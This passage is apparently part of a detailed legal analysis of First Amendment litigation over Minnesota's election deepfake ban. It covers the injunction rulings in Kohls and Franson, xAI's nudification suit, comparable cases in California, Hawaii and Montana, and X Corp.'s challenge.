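The plaintiffs answered that Hotchkiss had lost for lack of harm, because he had moved his child to another district and had not tried to attend a meeting since, while Franson was still posting. They also relied on *Ng v. Board of Regents* (2023), where the Eighth Circuit said delay matters only if the harm has already happened and the court cannot restore the earlier situation. The plaintiff in that case wanted a university gymnastics team reinstated, but most of the coaches and other gymnasts had left by the time he asked. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute petition compared Franson's position to living under a ban on criticising the government, which would do as much harm in its tenth year as in its first.

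This is a strong argument about the harm itself, which does not become repairable because a plaintiff waits. But the courts treated delay mainly as evidence of how urgently the plaintiff needed an injunction. If she has lived with a law for 16 months, a judge has some reason to think she can live with it until the case ends. *Ng* does not settle the matter for Franson either, because Provinzino cited it for the rule that unreasonable delay can be enough to deny an injunction.

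### The vote as a self-inflicted harm

Provinzino gave a second, independent reason for finding no irreparable harm. Franson had voted for the law, so her injury was partly "self-inflicted". Provinzino wrote that Franson would have voted against the law if she had really thought it a dire threat to free speech.

This reason is much less convincing than the delay. The bill would easily have passed without Franson's vote, and she says she voted for it because of its other provisions. The plaintiffs also pointed out that none of the cases Provinzino cited involved a legislator's vote on a package of measures. Colloton did not adopt this reason and used the vote only as evidence that Franson had known about the law since 2023.

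### No guidance on the constitutional question

The appeal delayed the plaintiffs' case, because after filing it in February 2025 they agreed to pause the case in the trial court until the appeal was over. At the oral argument in October, their lawyer said they wanted "guidance" on their constitutional claims. Colloton replied that the court "does not sit to dispense guidance" on matters it does not need to decide. He added that the trial court could probably have made progress towards a final ruling during the year the plaintiffs had spent on the appeal.

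The panel's ruling allows both plaintiffs to continue their challenge. Kohls may offer new evidence of standing, which could include his unlabelled reposts. Franson may still seek a permanent injunction at the end of the case, and her delay in asking for a preliminary one will not automatically count against her then. Provinzino had likewise written that she would eventually decide Franson's constitutional claims.

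The petition for rehearing was still pending in late March, when the plaintiffs' lawyers publicised coverage of it in Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Just the News* (2026). The Eighth Circuit denied the petition on a Wednesday, most likely in early April 2026. The judges gave no reasons, according to MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*.

The MediaPost article also wrongly said that the panel had upheld the "dismissal" of the lawsuit. Provinzino had not dismissed it. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) correctly reported that the state could keep enforcing the law while the litigation continued.

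### The delay argument in xAI's lawsuit

Ellison's office soon used the same argument against a much larger opponent, Elon Musk's AI company xAI. On May 7, 2026, Minnesota enacted a ban on "nudification", the use of AI to turn photographs of real people into fake nudes. The law was due to take effect on August 1. xAI sued on July 27 and asked for emergency relief two days later.

In a two-page *Order* (2026), Judge Donovan Frank refused to block it before that date. He wrote that xAI's delay of nearly three months (83 days) in asking for relief suggested that the harm was not immediate, and he cited Provinzino's ruling that a plaintiff can sue on the day a law is enacted. Franson had waited 102 days after the 2024 amendments took effect, so under Frank's approach she might have lost even if the courts had counted from that later date.

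Frank denied a preliminary injunction on September 4, writing that a company that "genuinely feared irreparable harm" would have acted more quickly (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026). He also found that the public interest strongly favoured the state. He called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for later (MPR News, 2026). Within days he also refused to suspend the law during xAI's appeal, again because of the company's delay (Miller, *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal*, 2026).

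On October 2 the Eighth Circuit blocked the nudification law while the appeal continues. xAI had disputed the finding of delay, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). But *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban* (Carmenaty, 2026) reports that the court's one-sentence order gave no explanation. The judges may have disagreed with Frank about the delay or thought xAI's free-speech claim was strong enough to outweigh it.

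## The undecided free-speech question and rulings on similar laws

The delay ruling left the free-speech claims for Provinzino to decide later. In August 2026, the Eighth Circuit ruled against Minnesota over another election law, a ban on knowingly false information about voting, and she will have to follow that decision. Trial judges in California, Hawaii and Montana have also ruled against laws on political deepfakes. Their decisions do not bind her, and some differences between those laws and Minnesota's help the state.

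### The case for and against strict scrutiny

A law that restricts speech because of its subject or message must usually pass strict scrutiny, which requires the state to prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. The law fails if a less restrictive measure would serve that interest. Section 609.771 appears to restrict speech based on its content, because a prosecutor must examine what a video depicts to determine whether the law covers it.

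The plaintiffs rely mainly on *281 Care Committee v. Arneson* (2014), in which the Eighth Circuit struck down a Minnesota ban on knowingly or recklessly false statements about ballot questions. The court applied strict scrutiny even though the statements were false. The plaintiffs' lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute argued in their opening brief that the deepfake law has the same faults, because the legislature had little evidence of harm and political opponents can go to court at a damaging moment. They also argued that the requirement of knowledge or recklessness did not save the earlier law.

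Ellison's side describes a much narrower law. States United emphasises that it covers realistic depictions of real people, made without their consent and shared to affect an election. This distinguishes it from the ballot-question law, under which officials had to judge the truth of political arguments. The deepfake law lets candidates and critics lie or make any accusation in their own voices. The state only has to show that the person in the recording did not say or do what it depicts.

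But the Supreme Court has also protected lies about simple facts. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), it struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having received a military medal, a claim anyone could check.

The plaintiffs also argue that the law favours some viewpoints, which would make it unconstitutional even without strict scrutiny. A campaign can use a realistic fake of its own candidate with her consent, but a critic cannot expect to get that consent. This argument is weaker, because an admirer who posts a flattering fake without permission also breaks the law, and requiring consent is a natural way to protect people from false recordings of themselves.

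### Replies, labels and parody

The state's best argument against relying on counterspeech is that a fake recording is hard to rebut. If Harris denies saying something, she has to persuade people who believe they heard her say it. West's declaration gave the state some evidence that replies don't reach everyone. The plaintiffs answered that fact-checkers had already examined the Harris video, that a state agency could do the same, and that defamation law covers the worst cases. Under strict scrutiny, the state has to prove that these alternatives would fail, and general evidence about how people react to deepfakes may not be enough.

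A law requiring a label would restrict less speech than a ban. But the plaintiffs' lawyers can't rely much on this argument, because they have attacked compulsory labels in California and Montana. They can argue more strongly for voluntary labels, such as the notes that X users add to misleading posts.

They also object that the law has no express parody exception, which matters most for unlabelled satire. The mental-state requirement does not protect satirists, because they know their own material is fake.

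The vagueness claim is also strongest here, because the state's lawyers, Newsom and Provinzino all judged the unlabelled Harris video differently. A person deciding whether to repost it could reasonably want a clearer rule.

A wrong guess could end Franson's political career. The plaintiffs argue that the forfeiture and disqualification penalties are unconstitutional in themselves, and the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute describes the 2024 provision on its case page as apparently unique. Even if the plaintiffs won on this point, a judge could remove those penalties and leave the crime in place.

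### California's two laws

Kohls has won a similar case in California, where he sued over the two bills Newsom signed after the Harris video spread. Judge John Mendez ruled against both, for different reasons.

The first, AB 2655, required large online platforms to block or label certain deceptive election content. Mendez struck it down in August 2025, Bloomberg Law's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* reported. According to Particle.news' *Federal Judge Strikes Down California's Election Deepfake Ban*, he relied only on Section 230, the federal law that generally shields platforms from liability for their users' posts, and did not decide the First Amendment question. The ruling therefore has little bearing on a case about people who make or share deepfakes themselves.

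The second law, AB 2839, is much closer to Minnesota's. It covered digitally created or altered media that would look authentic to a reasonable person and was likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. It also covered some false depictions of election officials and voting equipment. Satirists could post such material only with a label in a prescribed format. Anyone who received the material could sue for damages, even if the defendant had only reposted it.

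Mendez, of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, blocked most of AB 2839 in October 2024 and made his ruling permanent on August 29, 2025, in *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). He accepted that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections. The examples before him included robocalls in 2024 that appeared to come from Joe Biden and urged people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. Minnesota's legislators had no such example when they passed their law in 2023, but Ellison can cite the robocalls now.

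The law failed because California had not shown that less restrictive measures were inadequate. The state's expert said political deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too fast for governments to counter. The plaintiffs' expert pointed to crowdsourced notes and AI fact-checking, which were already widely used. Mendez also held that the compulsory parody labels violated the First Amendment, and the headline of Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They 'Kill the Joke'* (2025) came from his reasoning. It is unclear whether California appealed.

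Two of his objections apply less well to Minnesota's law. He found viewpoint discrimination because California punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not those that helped one, whereas Minnesota's law covers both. He was also troubled that almost anyone could sue under California's law, while Minnesota allows far fewer people to sue. However, Minnesota's law allows jail sentences, which California's did not.

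### Hawaii and Montana

Violators of Hawaii's law did face possible jail time. The law banned deceptive AI-generated election content from February to November of even-numbered years unless the content carried a prominent disclaimer, according to The Washington Times (2026). In *Babylon Bee v. Lopez*, decided in January 2026, a federal judge ruled against the law, finding that the state had not shown that measures such as improving people's digital and political literacy would be inadequate.

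The Hawaii judge allowed satirists to sue, a point the plaintiffs' lawyers later used in Montana, in Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Reply Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Kohls did not get the same result in Minnesota, where the law treats satire differently. A satirist in Hawaii needed a disclaimer to be safe, while the Minnesota courts said that their state's law did not cover Kohls because of the label he already used.

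Montana's 2025 law also relied on disclaimers. In the 60 days before an election, it applied to AI-generated material that depicted a candidate or party with intent to injure their reputation or otherwise deceive a voter. Dan Bartel, a former state legislator, had sent mailers attacking politicians' voting records. According to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026), some showed candidates holding pride flags, and another showed a candidate dispensing ten-dollar bills from a gas pump. Candidates and their allies filed complaints.

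In August 2026 the state's election regulator, Christopher Gallus, concluded that the mailers were exempt as satire. KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI generated political content heard in federal court* quoted Bartel's lawyer objecting that the decision covered only three past complaints and gave no assurance about future mailers. On September 16, Judge Susan Watters found that the law probably violates the First Amendment. She barred the state from enforcing it against Bartel and his political committee, but not against anyone else, as MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) reported.

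*Montana Wanted to Stop AI Lies* (Manney, 2026), a commentary hostile to Montana's law, identified viewpoint discrimination as the judge's concern. If that is right, Minnesota can again distinguish its law, because it does not single out negative material. Minnesota's law also applies only to realistic material, so it would not cover the gas-pump picture, though it might cover a convincing image of a candidate with a flag she never held.

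All three rulings are still unfavorable to Minnesota. The state enacted a criminal ban, and judges have rejected even laws that let speakers avoid liability by adding a label.

### The Eighth Circuit on false statements about voting

The decision that matters most to Provinzino came on August 20, 2026. In 2023 Minnesota also made it a crime to spread information about voting that the speaker knows is materially false, with intent to stop someone from voting. The Minnesota Voters Alliance, an election-integrity group, wanted to tell people that felons who have left prison but are still under supervision cannot vote. State law lets them vote, but the group thinks that law violates the Minnesota constitution.

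The trial judge had ruled for the state. According to Ellison's appeal brief, *MVA v Ellison* (2023), the judge reasoned that the Minnesota Voters Alliance believed its own statements and so could not violate a ban on knowing falsehoods, and that the law would survive strict scrutiny anyway. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Ellison*, Judge Stras (2026) reversed that ruling for a panel that shared no judges with the *Kohls* panel. He ordered an injunction protecting the group and its members.

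The two Minnesota laws are similar in several ways.

| Feature | False voting information | Deepfakes |
|---|---|---|
| Mental state | Knows that the information is materially false | Knows that the item is a deep fake, or is reckless about it |
| Intent | To impede or prevent someone from voting | To injure a candidate or influence the result |
| Must anyone be deceived? | No | No |
| Period | 60 days before an election | 90 days before a nominating convention, and after absentee voting starts |
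| Private lawsuits | Anyone injured by a violation | The person depicted, or a candidate injured or likely to be |
| Court orders before the speech | Yes | Yes |

Stras first rejected the argument that the First Amendment does not protect such speech at all. States can punish fraud, he explained, because someone relies on the lie and is harmed by it, but Minnesota's law required only a knowing falsehood and a bad intention. He found no historical tradition of treating false statements about voting as unprotected, although misleading voters can do serious harm.

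He then applied strict scrutiny, citing *281 Care Committee* for the rule on false political speech. He assumed that preventing confusion among voters might be a compelling interest, and found that the law restricted both too much and too little:

- It restricted too much because counterspeech was available. The state had contact details for every felon under supervision and could have told them their rights directly. Private lawsuits also gave the group's opponents a way to harass it.
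- It restricted too little because it left related falsehoods alone. Someone could tell 16-year-olds that they were allowed to vote, which also threatens an election.

Much of this will help Kohls and Franson. The deepfake law does not require that anyone be deceived either, it carries criminal penalties, and it does not cover written lies or skilled human impersonations. Ellison's lawyers can no longer argue that speech loses protection simply because it is a knowing falsehood about an election.

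They can still argue that counterspeech works less well against deepfakes. Stras thought it would work especially well in that case because the government knew exactly whom to reach, but no one has a list of the people who saw a deepfake on X. He also relied on felons' voting rights being open to dispute, which meant the state was endorsing one side of a debate. There is no comparable debate about whether Harris recorded the words in Kohls's video. But Stras cited *Alvarez* to show that a falsehood is not punishable just because the facts are certain.

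The ruling also threatens the deepfake law's provision for civil injunctions, which is similar to one in the voting law. The voting law allowed a judge to stop speech on a "reasonable basis to believe" that a violation was coming. Stras called this a prior restraint, an order forbidding speech before it happens, and objected that the law had no procedural safeguards. An order made shortly before an election could silence someone until the vote was over. Even if a court strikes down the deepfake law's injunction provision, the criminal ban could survive, because Minnesota courts try to remove as little of an unconstitutional law as possible.

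Stras's ruling on vagueness helped the state. He held that words such as "impede" and "interfere" have ordinary meanings and that hard cases at the margins do not make a law too vague. Provinzino could reason the same way about the deepfake law's realism test, which depends on what a reasonable person would believe. That test is less familiar than those words, but judges and juries routinely apply reasonable-person standards.

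The decision is less useful on the two points that defeated the injunction in *Kohls*, a case Stras did not cite. He listed irreparable harm among the factors for an injunction but did not analyse it separately or discuss delay. This fits the plaintiffs' view that a likely free-speech violation is usually enough, but it does not overturn the finding against Franson. On standing, he wrote that at this stage "allegations are what matter", which is hard to reconcile with the "clear showing" that Colloton required of Kohls. But the Voters Alliance also faced a more concrete threat, because Anoka County had already made a legal claim against it.

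### Is a fake recording more like defamation or fraud?

Minnesota's best chance may be to argue that a deepfake puts words in a real person's mouth, which the Voters Alliance did not do. The Montana Legislature made this argument in the preamble to its own law, comparing a deepfake to forcing someone to speak on camera under threat.

The deepfake law is a poor match for fraud because it requires neither a victim who relied on the recording nor a loss. Stras identified the same gap in the voting law. A voter who changes her mind because of a fake video has been wronged, but courts have not traditionally treated that as fraud.

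Defamation is a closer comparison. A realistic recording asserts that a particular person said particular words, and the Supreme Court accepted in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991) that invented quotations can be defamatory. Public figures suing for defamation must prove knowledge of falsity or reckless disregard for the truth, and the deepfake law has a similar mental-state requirement. If someone secretly fabricates a recording of a candidate admitting to a bribe, the First Amendment probably does not stop the state from providing a remedy.

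But section 609.771 covers far more than defamation, which requires damage to reputation. The law applies equally to a fake in which a candidate gives a better speech than she really gave. Mendez noticed a similar problem with California's law, which protected "electoral prospects" as well as reputation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which supported that law, compared it to bans on impersonation and on misusing a person's likeness, but conceded that it went further than those bans.

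Limiting the law to defamatory fakes would help it survive a free-speech challenge, though perhaps not enough. States cannot always single out one kind of unprotected speech for punishment because of its content. In *Grimmett v. Freeman* (2023), another federal appeals court relied partly on this principle in ruling against a North Carolina law on derogatory reports about candidates.

Under existing precedents, the plaintiffs are more likely than not to win at least their claim that the law is invalid as applied to Franson's repost. A facial challenge is harder because the law also covers malicious fakes that the state probably can punish. Mendez suggested that California could limit its law to falsehoods about when, where and how to vote, or to speech that actually interferes with voting. The first option looks riskier after the Voters Alliance decision, at least where the voting rules are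 in dispute. Even so, a ban on fake recordings that trick people into not voting would be much easier to defend than Minnesota's current law.

### X's lawsuit and the wait for a ruling

X Corp. sued Ellison over the same law in April 2025, and the case also went to Provinzino. The company called the law vague, overbroad and a prior restraint, according to the commentary *X Corp. Takes On Minnesota*. It also argued that Section 230 overrides the law.

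In July 2025 the judge paused X's constitutional claims until the *Kohls* appeal was over but let the Section 230 claim go ahead, as Internet Cases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025) explained. She rejected that claim on December 2 for lack of standing, because X had offered no evidence that it ever shares deepfakes with the intent the crime requires. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* quoted her description of the company as "agnostic" about why its users post them.

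X later amended its complaint. In September 2026 Ellison asked the court to dismiss the new version, arguing that X still faced no credible threat of prosecution (Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*). X's neutrality makes this argument harder for it to answer than for Kohls and Franson, who openly want to influence elections. X says it mostly leaves moderation to its users, so it has to explain how it could commit this crime.

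Holding *Kohls* for possible coordination with X's suit makes sense, since the same judge would otherwise have to decide the same constitutional questions twice. But it also means a dispute over X's standing could delay a ruling on Franson's claims, even though the Eighth Circuit has already accepted Franson's standing. No later order in either case had been found by early December 2026.
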